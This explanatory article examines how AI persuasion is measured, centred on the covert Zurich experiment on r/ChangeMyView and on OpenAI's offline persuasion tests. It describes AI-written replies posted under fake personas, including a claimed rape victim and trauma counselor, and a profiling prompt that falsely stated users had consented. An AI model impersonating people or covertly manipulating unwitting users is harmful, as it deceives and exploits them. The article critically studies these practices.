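# How to measure AI persuasion without experimenting on unwitting people

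## The covert Reddit experiment and how persuasion is measured

Research on AI persuasion measures how much text from a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, changes what people think or do. In most studies, participants know they are taking part. They sign up, state an opinion, read a message or talk to a chatbot, and state their opinion again. In a covert field test, researchers run the experiment in a real setting on people who do not know they are in one. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich ran such a test on r/ChangeMyView, a debate forum on Reddit. The team posted AI-written replies under accounts that looked like those of ordinary members.

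The paper reported that the AI-written replies changed minds several times more often than human ones, and it argued that a test on people who knew about it could not have answered the question. The forum's moderators, Reddit and several research ethicists condemned the study, and the team dropped its plans to publish. The claim that the test had to be covert to be realistic can be judged separately from the study's ethics, starting with what the team did.

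### ChangeMyView and the delta

Reddit consists of many forums, called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. The subreddit ChangeMyView has nearly four million members. A user, known as the original poster, opens a thread by stating a view and inviting challenges to it. Every direct reply must dispute at least part of that view. If a reply changes the original poster's view, they award it a delta (∆).

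A poster can award a delta without fully changing their mind. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the anonymous extended abstract of the study, reproduces a thread whose original poster wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. One member replied that unequal pay would breed resentment between departments, and got a delta for raising factors the poster had ignored. Another got one for proposing better pay for all teachers. The poster was still defending the original idea elsewhere in the thread. A delta is therefore a public yes-or-no signal that something shifted, and does not measure how far.

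The forum appeals to persuasion researchers because people go there asking for counterarguments and record their own changes of mind without a questionnaire.

### How the researchers posted their replies

The team built a largely automatic procedure with six steps.

1. **Filtering.** A language model with web search screened new posts and dropped any that called for knowledge of events after December 2023, the earliest date at which the training data of the models in use ended.
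2. **Random assignment.** The team's software allotted each remaining post by chance to one of three conditions. In the *generic* condition the models received only the post's title and text. In the *personalized* condition they also received a profile of the original poster. In the *community-aligned* condition the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the team had trained further on older comments that had won deltas. The software balanced the draw by topic and by reading difficulty, so that no condition would end up with, say, most of the simple posts.
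3. **Profiling.** For the personalized condition only, a model went through the original poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. **Drafting.** The models produced 16 candidate replies to each post. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shared the work in the generic and personalized conditions.
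5. **Ranking.** Another model compared the drafts two at a time in a knock-out tournament until one remained.
6. **Posting.** The winning draft went up from one of the team's accounts after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes and never less than 10. An instant reply would have looked odd, which is presumably the reason for the wait.

A researcher checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted. Even so, the forum's moderators, writing as the CMV Mod Team (2025) in *META*, listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators also objected that the ethics commission had authorized arguments based on the poster's values, but the team had switched to personalized ones without consulting it again. The instructions given to the model for the profiling step falsely stated that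 the Reddit users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. The technology news site 404 Media reprinted those instructions in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### What the team reported

The team measured persuasion by the share of comments that earned a delta. For the human baseline, it used other users' direct replies to original posters, and counted a reply as earning a delta if one appeared anywhere in the discussion below it.

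| Condition | Delta rate | 95% confidence interval | Rank among frequent human commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 99th percentile |
| Generic | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 98th percentile |
| Community-aligned | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 88th percentile |
| Human baseline | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 | not applicable |

The confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. The intervals for the personalized and generic replies overlap almost entirely, so the study offers no real evidence that profiling people made the arguments more persuasive, though profiling was among the things that most angered the forum. Training a model on the forum's winning comments seems to have made its replies less persuasive, since that condition did about half as well as the other two.

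The finding that AI can beat people at persuasion no longer depends on this study. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, which found AI systems more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

The Zurich team commented on 1,061 posts, then discarded the 583 (more than half) that had since disappeared from the forum. Its rates are based on the remaining 478.

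The researchers gave Reddit users a different count, saying that they had made 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas. Those figures appear in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzes the wording of the comments in an archive that the moderators released with Reddit's authorization. That archive holds only 1,532 comments from 33 accounts on 1,515 threads. Nobody involved seems to have explained the gap outright, but removals probably account for much of it. Reddit's spam filters had "shadowbanned" 21 of the team's 34 accounts, which normally means hiding an account's posts from everyone else without telling its owner. 404 Media also reported that hundreds of the comments vanished overnight once the story broke. The abstract's lower figure of 1,061 may leave out later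 comments, since the abstract describes the experiment as still running.

The success rate depends on which comments are counted. Dividing 137 deltas by 1,783 comments gives 7.7%, while the three conditions average about 14.6% in the sample of 478, if they were of equal size. Comments that nobody could see would unfairly lower the first figure, and threads that their authors deleted early might too. Still, the headline rates apply to a selected set of posts, and outsiders cannot recalculate them from the archive because it does not record each comment's condition.

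### The reaction

The researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data, and the moderators told the forum's members on 26 April. ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if asked. They filed an ethics complaint asking the university to advise against publication, apologize publicly, review how the study was approved, and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*).

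The university issued a formal warning to the principal investigator. It declined to oppose publication, saying that the project had yielded important insights at minimal risk and that its ethics commission had no legal power to stop a paper. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. Reddit also banned the accounts. The researchers then decided not to publish, and later apologized.

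Responsibility for the study remained in dispute. According to the abstract, the university's ethics committee approved it. The university says the committee called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team did not follow it. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university also maintains that the lead researcher left its employment in September 2024, before the experiment began.

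### Random assignment, control groups and percentage points

Experiments on persuasion use random assignment, which means that chance decides who gets the persuasive message. If people chose for themselves, those who picked the message might already have been wavering, and a later difference between them and everyone else would prove little. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so any later difference comes from either the message or luck. Statistics can estimate how large a difference luck alone would be likely to produce.

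The comparison also needs a control group of participants who get no persuasive message or who chat with the AI about something neutral. Suppose 200 people rate their support for a congestion charge on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average is 40. Researchers randomly assign half of them to a chatbot that argues for the charge and half to one that talks about cooking. Afterwards, the first group averages 52 and the cooking group averages 43. The cooking chatbot didn't discuss the charge, so something else must have caused that group's 3-point rise, perhaps the news or answering the same question twice. The same influences presumably affected the other group, so the effect of the arguments is 52 minus 43, or 9 percentage points (pp), rather than the 12 that a before-and-after comparison would suggest.

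*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with this structure, which randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. One group used a chatbot that, over eight weeks, quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A control group used an ordinary chatbot. The third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, and the one open conversation moved it by 21.

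The Zurich study randomly assigned posts to one of three kinds of AI reply. It had no randomly chosen set of posts without AI replies, and its human baseline came from whatever other users happened to write. The study is therefore a proper experiment for comparing generic with personalized replies, but not for comparing AI with people.

Percentage points also express the difference between two percentages, which can give quite a different impression than their ratio. The Zurich team summarized its result as persuasive rates "between three and six times higher than the human baseline." The same replies beat the baseline by about 6 to 15 percentage points. Neither figure can be converted into a shift on a 0–100 scale. An average shift of 9 points could mean that nearly everyone softened slightly or that a few people reversed their views, and either kind of person could award a delta.

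### Consent and deception

Informed consent means that a person agrees to take part in a study after learning what it involves. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explained the usual reasoning in an interview with the Swiss research magazine Horizons, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She argues that research participants provide a service and that researchers owe them information about the risks, even when the risks are low.

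Researchers can get consent without revealing everything about a study. In misinformation studies, for example, they may tell participants that the subject is news reading in general, because people who expect false headlines read with more suspicion. According to Swissinfo, Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, two psychologists who work on misinformation, defend this practice as long as researchers tell people at the outset that they are in a study, get explicit consent for the use of their data, and take steps to avoid harming them. Participants may then be mistaken about the purpose of the study, but they have chosen to be studied and can leave.

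The original posters on ChangeMyView made no such choice. The researchers deceived them about who was writing, but the more basic problem is that the posters did not know there was a study to refuse. People arguing about the experiment in public often called both problems "deception," but they are separate. A researcher can hide the fact that a reply comes from an AI and still tell participants that they are in an experiment.

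Ethics committees sometimes allow research without prior consent, and Hurst named four conditions for this. The risk must be no greater than that of daily life, no other scientific method must be able to answer the question, and the expected knowledge must justify the waiver. The researchers must also debrief participants as soon as possible afterwards, explaining what the study did and why, and let them withdraw their data. Research inside a community also needs the agreement of an authority in that community, and she counted the moderators as one. She thought the invented trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, but that a committee might not have foreseen this.

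The Zurich team's defense relied on the condition about other methods. The team told the forum's users that "an unaware setting was necessary" to test the models' persuasive power in realistic scenarios.

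## The argument that only covert tests are realistic

*Can AI Change Your View?* opens by explaining why the Zurich team used a live forum. Earlier studies had found that language models could match or outdo people at persuasion, but the team saw "fundamental limitations in ecological validity" in that work. Ecological validity is how closely a study's conditions, people and outcomes match the real situation it describes. Many of the earlier studies relied on crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for money and know that researchers are observing them. The studies also took place in controlled environments, which the team thought missed much of what influences people when they change their minds elsewhere.

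Together with what the researchers later told the forum, this makes an argument in five steps:

1. Participants in ordinary persuasion experiments work for pay and know that researchers are watching them.
2. This knowledge changes how they respond to a persuasive message.
3. Real persuasion happens in uncontrolled settings, which ordinary experiments leave out.
4. Asking for consent would destroy the thing the researchers want to measure.
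5. The knowledge is worth the intrusion.

Most participants in persuasion experiments do know they are in a study, and real settings are messier than surveys. These facts give researchers a reason to experiment on live forums, but not yet a reason to hide the experiment. The case for hiding it depends on the claims about awareness and consent, and on whether the result justifies experimenting on people who never agreed to take part.

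### Five parts of realism

A persuasion study can be realistic in some ways and not in others. For example, a study on a real forum can measure something that hardly matters, while one on a mock-up measures something that does. Five parts of realism are worth separating.

| Part | What would match real life | What hiding the study adds |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | People do not know that researchers are studying them | All of it, since consent tells people that a study exists |
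| Exposure | People come across the message as they normally would, and can ignore it | Little, since consenting people can also come across messages in daily use |
| Population | The participants resemble the people whose persuasion matters | People who would have refused, though only those who use the chosen site |
| Setting | Other voices, an audience and the site's own customs are present | Access to communities that would have refused |
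| Outcome | The measure captures what matters, such as a lasting belief or a vote | Nothing, and it makes follow-up questions difficult |

A covert field test does sample a more realistic population, because it includes people who turn down studies, and they may be more suspicious or more stubborn than people who sign up. But the realistic setting comes from the forum itself, which has the same arguments and audience whether or not its members know about the experiment. Secrecy therefore matters to the setting only when the community would have refused the study.

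Covertness can also make the outcome measure worse. Researchers can't easily send a questionnaire two months later to someone who has never heard of the study, so they have to use whatever the site already records, which on ChangeMyView was the delta.

### What people do when they know the hypothesis

Participants who know they are in a study could distort its results in two ways. They might guess what the researcher hopes to find and act accordingly, which is called a demand effect. Or they might behave differently simply because someone is watching, which researchers usually call an observer effect or a Hawthorne effect.

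Persuasion experiments look vulnerable to demand effects. A participant gives an opinion, hears an argument against it and gives an opinion again, so the purpose is easy to guess. A polite participant might shift their answer a few points toward the argument without changing their mind.

*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) told participants the hypothesis to test whether people do this. It repeated five published political science experiments in five online surveys with more than 12,000 people. In one experiment, everyone read a news article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally. Some participants, chosen at random, got a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. The survey then asked everyone how willing they would be to allow the rally.

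Before the experiment began, a second random draw decided what participants would learn about its purpose. Some learned nothing, some got a hint, and some read exactly what the researchers expected to find. If participants try to help researchers, the free-speech version should have a larger effect on those who know the hypothesis. The quantity of interest is therefore a difference between two differences:

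*demand effect = (treatment group − control group, among people who know the hypothesis) − (treatment group − control group, among people who have learned nothing about it)*

On average, across the five experiments, it was indistinguishable from zero. At least some people had taken in the information, since an explicit statement raised the share who could later pick out the hypothesis by up to 22 percentage points.

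Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a $0.25 bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment on military force and by 5 in one on welfare. It made no difference in samples from a commercial survey company. Some people can evidently shift their answers to support a hypothesis when paid to, but few seem to do so without payment.

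They also made a pessimistic estimate of how much demand could inflate measured effects. About 38% of the participants in one analysis had guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment without help, and the next experiment had a 6-point larger effect on them than on the others. That gap could have been due to chance. If the whole gap was real and caused by demand, it would inflate an average effect by two to three points, for example from 18 to 21. When they subtracted three points from each of 40 effects in other researchers' experiments, only two lost statistical significance.

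Three percentage points of inflation would be serious for a persuasion study that found a 2-point shift, but would hardly matter for the 21-point shift that one openly persuasive conversation produced in the eight-week chatbot experiment.

### Bounding the effect

Economists have approached the problem by telling participants outright what the researchers expect. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) told some participants that they expected them to do more of something than they normally would, and told others that they expected them to do less. If the hints in an ordinary study are weaker than these statements, the answer people would have given without any hints lies between the answers of the two groups.

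De Quidt and colleagues applied this to 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or working for a reward, with about 19,000 participants. Telling participants plainly what the researchers expected moved responses by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are, so if opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, this is a shift of about 4 points. A stronger version, which told participants that they would be doing the researchers a favor, moved responses by 0.6 standard deviations, or about 18 points on the same scale.

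The larger figure shows that participants will oblige a researcher who asks them outright. Few studies do that, so the smaller figure is the better guide to ordinary experiments. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest researcher could use such pressure to produce a false finding. They pushed participants in opposite directions on the two sides of four well-known comparisons, but never erased or reversed a result. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed this literature and concluded that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

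One reason for caution in applying Mummolo and Peterson's findings to AI persuasion is that the reassuring results might come from people who weren't paying attention. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, relays this interpretation. Mummolo and Peterson had noticed inattention themselves, since many participants could not pick out a hypothesis they had read minutes earlier. Someone who spends ten minutes arguing with a chatbot is probably more engaged than someone skimming a survey, and might be more inclined to give answers that favor the chatbot or its makers.

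The other, more basic reason is that everyone in these experiments knew they were in a study. Mummolo and Peterson compared people who knew the hypothesis with people who did not, but even the second group knew they were being studied, unlike the users of ChangeMyView. This research can therefore rule out large demand effects in ordinary surveys, but not an effect of simply being observed.

### What people do when they know someone is watching

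The Zurich team cited three papers on the biases of participants who know that researchers are observing them. Two deal with biases in crowdsourced data. The third, *Observer Effect in Social Media Use* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), uses data from people who agreed to share their Facebook activity, including past posts. On average, the data covered 82 months before enrollment and five months after it. The preprint covers 572 participants, while the abstract of the version published in 2024 gives the number as "300+".

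The researchers sorted the participants into five groups by personality and ability. They used each group's past posting to forecast what it would have posted if nobody had enrolled, and subtracted the forecast from what it did post. They repeated the analysis on 150 randomly chosen dates before enrollment and almost never found a comparable change, so the changes after enrollment were probably not ordinary fluctuation.

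In the first two weeks, one group posted 44% less often than forecast and another 26% less, while two others posted 36% and 70% more. The first two groups then drifted back toward normal, but the other two were still 17% and 24% above forecast over 100 days. Most participants also used "I" and "me" less, which Saha and colleagues took as a sign that people were sharing less about themselves.

A smaller study, *How we browse* (2021), found much less change in behavior. Researchers recorded people's web browsing for two weeks, and only 2 of 31 participants said afterwards that they had behaved differently. People may not notice such changes, or may not admit them.

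So awareness can change what people do online, and the Zurich team was right to worry about it. But the Facebook study measured how much people post and which words they use, which is only weak evidence about persuasion. Because some groups did more and others less, the result gives no reason to think that informed participants are easier or harder to persuade than unaware ones, or that the distortion lasts, at least for the groups that went back to normal.

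Original posters on ChangeMyView write for strangers, expect them to criticize the post, and award deltas in public. Much of the self-consciousness that a researcher's presence might cause is presumably there already.

The Zurich team could have measured the effect of awareness directly by showing the same replies to people who had agreed to take part and comparing the results. It had no such group, so its data cannot show how much difference covertness made, if any.

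### Comparing the laboratory with the field

A broader check is to run the same experiment in an artificial setting and a natural one. *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field* (Coppock and Green, 2015) reviewed studies that did this and reanalyzed a set of them. It found "quite strong" agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that the laboratory and the field ranked the effects in the same order and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. *Errata on Coppock and Green (2015)* later corrected six misstated claims in the article, but the 0.73 is unchanged.

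Laboratory and field studies differ in awareness, setting, population and often outcome. If awareness alone changed which messages work best, the laboratory and field rankings would hardly agree this well. A rank correlation shows that whatever works better in the laboratory tends to work better outside, but it does not show whether the effects are the same size. Informed experiments should therefore be fairly good at finding out whether one model or style of argument persuades more than another. They are less reliable for predicting how many people on a particular site will change their minds.

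The agreement between laboratory and field results also depends on the subject. Greg Mitchell, a social psychologist at the University of Virginia, collected 217 laboratory-field comparisons from 82 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Great Results in the Lab Hold Up in the Field?*, he found high agreement overall but large differences between areas of research, with much higher agreement in the psychology of work than elsewhere. AI persuasion is too new to have such a track record, so the general figure is only a rough guide.

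### How realistic the Zurich study was

The Zurich study was covert, so it could test unaware participants on a real forum. It was less realistic in other respects, sometimes less so than an ordinary survey experiment might have been.

The people who received the AI replies were an unusual audience, because they had just published a view and asked strangers to argue against it. The dangers that the team warned about, such as networks of fake accounts swaying an election, involve people who have not asked for arguments. A voter scrolling past a political comment has no duty to answer it and does not customarily announce a change of mind. The delta rates are therefore likely to be higher than the rates at which the same text would persuade people who were not looking for an argument, though the size of the difference cannot be determined from the study.

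The posts were also a selected group, because the filter on recent events would have removed most arguments about news from the months when the experiment ran, including the aftermath of the US presidential election. Someone running an influence campaign would probably care most about those arguments.

The phrase "human baseline" is also misleading. The team posted the winner of a tournament among 16 AI drafts and compared it with ordinary comments that other users had written once, some trying hard and others passing the time. A fair contest between AI and human arguments would have let the humans write several replies and post the best one, or would have posted an AI draft picked at random. The tournament is still a realistic picture of what a determined operator could do, because generating and ranking 16 drafts costs very little.

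The team partly addressed this objection by also ranking the AI replies against "experts", frequent commenters who had already earned at least 30 deltas, which is a much harder test than the average comment. The personalized replies did better than about 98% of the experts, the generic ones better than about 96%, and the community-aligned ones better than about 75%. The team also reported that its results held when it allowed for how soon after a post each reply appeared. These checks make it unlikely that the AI advantage comes purely from lazy human comments, though the experts, unlike the AI system, did not have 16 drafts to choose from.

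The CMV Mod Team objected that the findings were hard to interpret because the researchers had used several models for different parts of the work. This is a fair criticism of any claim about a particular model. It matters less when comparing personalized with generic replies, since the same three models wrote both.

It is also uncertain who the users were. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, an article from the University of Melbourne, criticizes the study for not controlling for bots, trolls or the way the delta system works. If a bot opened some of the threads, its deltas wouldn't show that a person had changed their mind. Researchers who recruit participants can try to check who they are, with mixed success, but covert researchers can't ask users to prove they are people.

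The team reported that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written its comments, and took this as a sign of how well AI text blends in. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because users would have had to make the accusation in public, and the forum's rules seem to discourage that. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 did not stop people from discussing the fake accounts in that one thread. Reddit's filters had also caught more than half of the accounts.

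### The deleted posts

The most serious statistical problem is that the team discarded 583 of its 1,061 threads, so its rates describe only the remaining 478.

If the discarded threads were spread evenly over the three conditions and none had produced a delta, the generic replies would have succeeded in 0.17 × 478 ÷ 1,061 of all cases, or about 0.08. The rate would also fall to about 0.08 for the personalized replies, and to 0.04 for the community-aligned ones. Compared with the human baseline of 0.03, the AI replies would be one and a half to three times as successful, instead of three to six times, and the success rate of the community-aligned replies would be hard to distinguish from that of ordinary comments.

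But that comparison is unfair to the AI, because it counts the AI's failures on deleted threads and leaves out those of human users, who had presumably replied to many of the same threads. If their replies also earned nothing there, the baseline would drop from 0.03 to about 0.01, and the generic replies would again be about six times as successful as the human ones. The correction cancels out as long as the same threads are missing on both sides and the AI replies did not affect which threads were deleted.

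Neither condition is certain. The abstract gives no rule for deleted threads in the baseline. If the team counted human comments on deleted threads but dropped its own, the reported gap is too wide. Posters might also have deleted threads because they found an AI reply strange or upsetting, which would remove failures from the AI's record, or because they were embarrassed at losing the argument, which would remove successes. The random assignment gave every thread an AI reply, so the team had no clean way to check whether its replies made deletion more likely.

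The total number of deltas gives a rough check on the assumption of zero successes on the discarded threads. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the reported rates imply about 70 deltas on the 478 surviving threads. The accounts earned a total of 137. The remaining 67 or so came either from discarded threads or from comments outside the 1,061, and the published figures don't show how many came from each. If all of them came from discarded threads, the success rate there would have been about 11%, not far below the 15% on surviving threads. The true rate over all threads is therefore probably somewhere between the pessimistic figures and the published ones.

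On a live site, people outside the study decide which observations stay in the data. An informed experiment also loses participants, but its researchers know how many people started, which group each was in and when they left.

### How covert tests compare with other designs

Researchers who study social media have met the same trade-off in other forms. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares seven ways of running experiments on or about social media and rates each as high, medium or low on nine properties. One is ecological validity, which covers the setting, the outcome and the make-up of the participants. Another is compliance, which covers consent, other ethical standards, the law and the platform's rules.

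Experiments that researchers run on a live platform through ordinary accounts, like the one in Zurich, scored high on ecological validity but low on compliance. They also scored low on control, because the researchers can do only what any user can do, and on isolation, because threads and users influence one another. Survey experiments scored high on compliance and control but low on ecological validity. Platforms' own experiments scored high on realism, but outside researchers need the company's permission to take part, and the users typically haven't given explicit consent.

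Condom-Tibau and colleagues recommend the remaining design with high ecological validity. Some newer networks, such as Bluesky, let outsiders build their own versions of parts of the service, including the feed that determines which posts a person sees. Researchers can build an experimental feed and invite people to switch to it. Those who accept can read about the study and consent, then keep using a real network with their real contacts. In this scoring, then, an experiment can rate high on realism even when participants know about it.

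The scores are the authors' own judgments, based on examples from the literature and revised over about four months of discussion until everyone agreed. The authors present them as a comparison of broad tendencies and warn against reading them as precise measurements. They were also scoring their own proposed approach. An experimental feed is well suited to testing a warning label or a new ranking of posts, but using one to test an AI that argues with people under a false identity would raise most of the old problems again. The comparison is useful mainly because it treats realism and consent as separate properties. Older designs usually gain one at the expense of the other, but the definitions don't require that tradeoff.

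### Whether consent would have spoiled the test

The researchers told the moderators that they had not disclosed the use of AI because disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible," which can be understood in two ways.

One argument for covert tests is that people respond differently to a reply when they know that an AI wrote it. This is plausible, and it matters for measuring what hidden AI accounts can do. But it only justifies hiding who wrote each reply, which researchers can do with participants' consent. Participants who know that some of the replies may come from an AI will probably read all of them more warily, as people who expect false headlines do. The target of a real influence campaign has had no such warning, so covert tests are more realistic in this respect. The size of this advantage is unknown. The evidence on demand effects suggests that it is modest for most people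 in most studies, though none of that evidence comes from arguments with a disguised AI.

The other reading is that the forum would have refused, as its moderators confirmed. In that case, asking for consent would have prevented the study on that forum rather than distorted the measurement, and a consent requirement is supposed to prevent a study when people don't want to take part.

De Quidt and colleagues grant that experiments on unaware people can remove demand effects and other threats to realism, but add that researchers can run only a limited range of studies this way. Besides this practical limit, covert tests of persuasion have another, because they work only while people assume that nobody is running one. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked in comments reported by Retraction Watch whether members of ChangeMyView would still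 trust that they weren't talking to bots. If they don't, the forum has lost something its members valued, and the next covert test there will be less realistic because people will be more suspicious.

Whether the knowledge was worth the intrusion therefore depends on how much the study added to what researchers could have learned by other means. The university considered the insights important, but the CMV Mod Team replied that the study "demonstrates nothing new," since research on personalized arguments and on AI-written ones already existed. That goes a little too far, because nobody had published a field experiment of this size on AI persuasion, and a finding from a live forum is some evidence that survey results carry over. But the covert test mainly added that confirmation, along with a success rate that applies to one forum and a filtered set of posts and is based on fewer than half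 of the replies the team counted.

The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had recently tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of ChangeMyView discussions, without posting anything to the forum. If a company could design a test without unwitting participants, they argued, a university should have been able to do the same.

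## Testing AI arguments against archived debates

The OpenAI test that the moderators mentioned belongs to a line of research that uses old ChangeMyView threads as data. Researchers work from downloaded copies of the posts and replies, with a record of which replies won deltas, so no forum member unknowingly receives an AI argument. They can also reuse the same threads to test any number of models. But the original posters cannot respond to a new argument, so someone else has to judge whether it would have changed their minds.

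### Pairs of replies with known outcomes

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) introduced the collection that much of this work still uses. It contains 20,626 threads, with about 1.26 million replies, from the forum's start in January 2013 to August 2015.

Tan and colleagues wanted to know what makes a reply succeed. If they had compared all winning replies with all losing ones, they might mostly have learned which posters were easy to convince. Instead they paired each winning reply with a losing reply to the same post, so that both had faced the same person and the same reasons. Among the losing replies in the thread, they chose the one whose opening comment used the most similar words. They measured this with the Jaccard similarity, after removing very common words:

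*J(A, B) = number of words that A and B share ÷ number of different words in A and B together*

Two replies that share 30 words and contain 120 different words between them have a similarity of 0.25. The researchers used only threads with at least ten challengers and at least three unsuccessful attempts before the poster's last comment, so the poster had probably read several failed arguments. They also dropped opening comments of fewer than 50 words, because many were questions. This left 3,456 pairs for building a prediction model and 807 pairs from later threads for testing it.

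In one pair, the poster thought drivers should choose their own speed. One challenger listed practical problems, such as who would decide what counts as reckless. Another asked the poster to imagine some drivers going 35 miles an hour and others going 65 on the same road, and won the delta.

The test is to pick the winner in each pair. Guessing gets half right. A model that used only the number of words in each opening comment got about 60%, because longer replies win more often, and one based on which words the replies used got 59.6%. A model that compared the words of the reply with those of the original post reached 65.1%. Winning replies tended to use content words that were not in the original post, which suggests that they brought in something new. They were also calmer and included more links. Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of these features caused replies to win.

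In *Persuasive Influence Detection* (2018), Hidey and McKeown later reached about 72% accuracy on the same kind of pair with a neural network that read all of a challenger's comments and took account of sentence order. The text therefore helps predict who wins, but their model still got more than a quarter of the outcomes wrong.

### How OpenAI scored its models

OpenAI used the archive to compare new AI replies with old human ones. OpenAI (2024) described the procedure in the system card for its model o1, a document about safety testing that accompanies a release:

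1. OpenAI collected existing posts from ChangeMyView.
2. It collected "existing persuasive human responses" to serve as the baseline.
3. It prompted each model to write a reply meant to persuade the original poster. The replies stayed offline.
4. Human evaluators read a post with a single reply, written by either a person or a model, and rated its persuasiveness from 1 to 5 using a rubric.
5. OpenAI collected 3,000 of these evaluations and compared the two sets of scores.

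It reported the result as a percentile, which it defined as the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one. The definition does not mention ties, which are common on a five-point scale. The usual convention counts each tie as half a win:

*percentile = P(AI reply rated higher) + ½ × P(both rated the same)*

Suppose four AI replies get ratings of 3, 4, 4 and 5, and four human replies get 2, 3, 4 and 4. Of the 16 possible pairs of an AI reply and a human reply, the AI reply is rated higher in 9, the same in 5 and lower in 2. Each tie counts as half a win, so the percentile is (9 + 2.5) ÷ 16, or about 72%. If ties counted for nothing, it would be 56%. To compare OpenAI's scores with another laboratory's, a reader would need to know how each laboratory counted ties.

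The percentile does not measure the size of the advantage. If evaluators gave every AI reply a 4 and every human reply a 3, the AI would score 100% with a lead of one point out of five. The percentile also compares single replies rather than people, although OpenAI suggested reading it roughly as the percentile that AI models reach "relative to humans." Someone who comments every day may have written many of the human replies.

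The Zurich team used "percentile" differently, ranking its AI replies among frequent commenters by the share of replies that won deltas. The generic replies ranked at the 98th percentile. Under OpenAI's formula, the same replies would score only 57%. Their delta rate was 0.17, against 0.03 for human replies, so most matches are ties in which neither reply won a delta, and the result is 0.5 + (0.17 − 0.03) ÷ 2. The Zurich figure is higher than OpenAI's scores of 80 to 90, but that doesn't mean the Zurich replies were more persuasive.

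### The scores and how stable they were

OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024, which covered the preview versions of o1, gave exact scores. Later cards gave only a range. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* reported the last result below, from a near-final version of o3-mini.

| Model | September 2024 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2 | not reported | not reported |
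| GPT-4o | 78.1 | about 80–90 | about 80–90 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | about 80–90 | not reported |
| o1-preview | 81.8 | about 80–90 | not reported |
| o1 | not reported | about 80–90 | about 80–90 |
| o3-mini | not reported | not reported | about 80–90 |

The September scores for o1-mini and o1-preview are for the versions with safety measures. Without those measures, they scored 68.4 and 75.7. OpenAI rated all of these o-series models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, as a medium persuasion risk. It described them as about as persuasive as human writers but not better than the best ones, and put "clear superhuman performance" above the 95th percentile. AI systems have since beaten world championship debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

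o1-mini gained roughly ten points in three months. OpenAI warned that its December results might differ slightly from the earlier ones, because it had included a newer GPT-4o and the final version of o1-preview, but neither change explains a jump in o1-mini. A different set of posts, human replies or evaluators may have moved the whole scale. If so, a difference of ten points between two models is meaningful only if OpenAI tested them in the same round.

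### What OpenAI did with persuasion testing after 2025

In February 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* still listed persuasion among four categories of risk, again rated medium. Under the rules at the time, OpenAI could not deploy a model rated above medium in any category, so the ChangeMyView test contributed to a decision about release.

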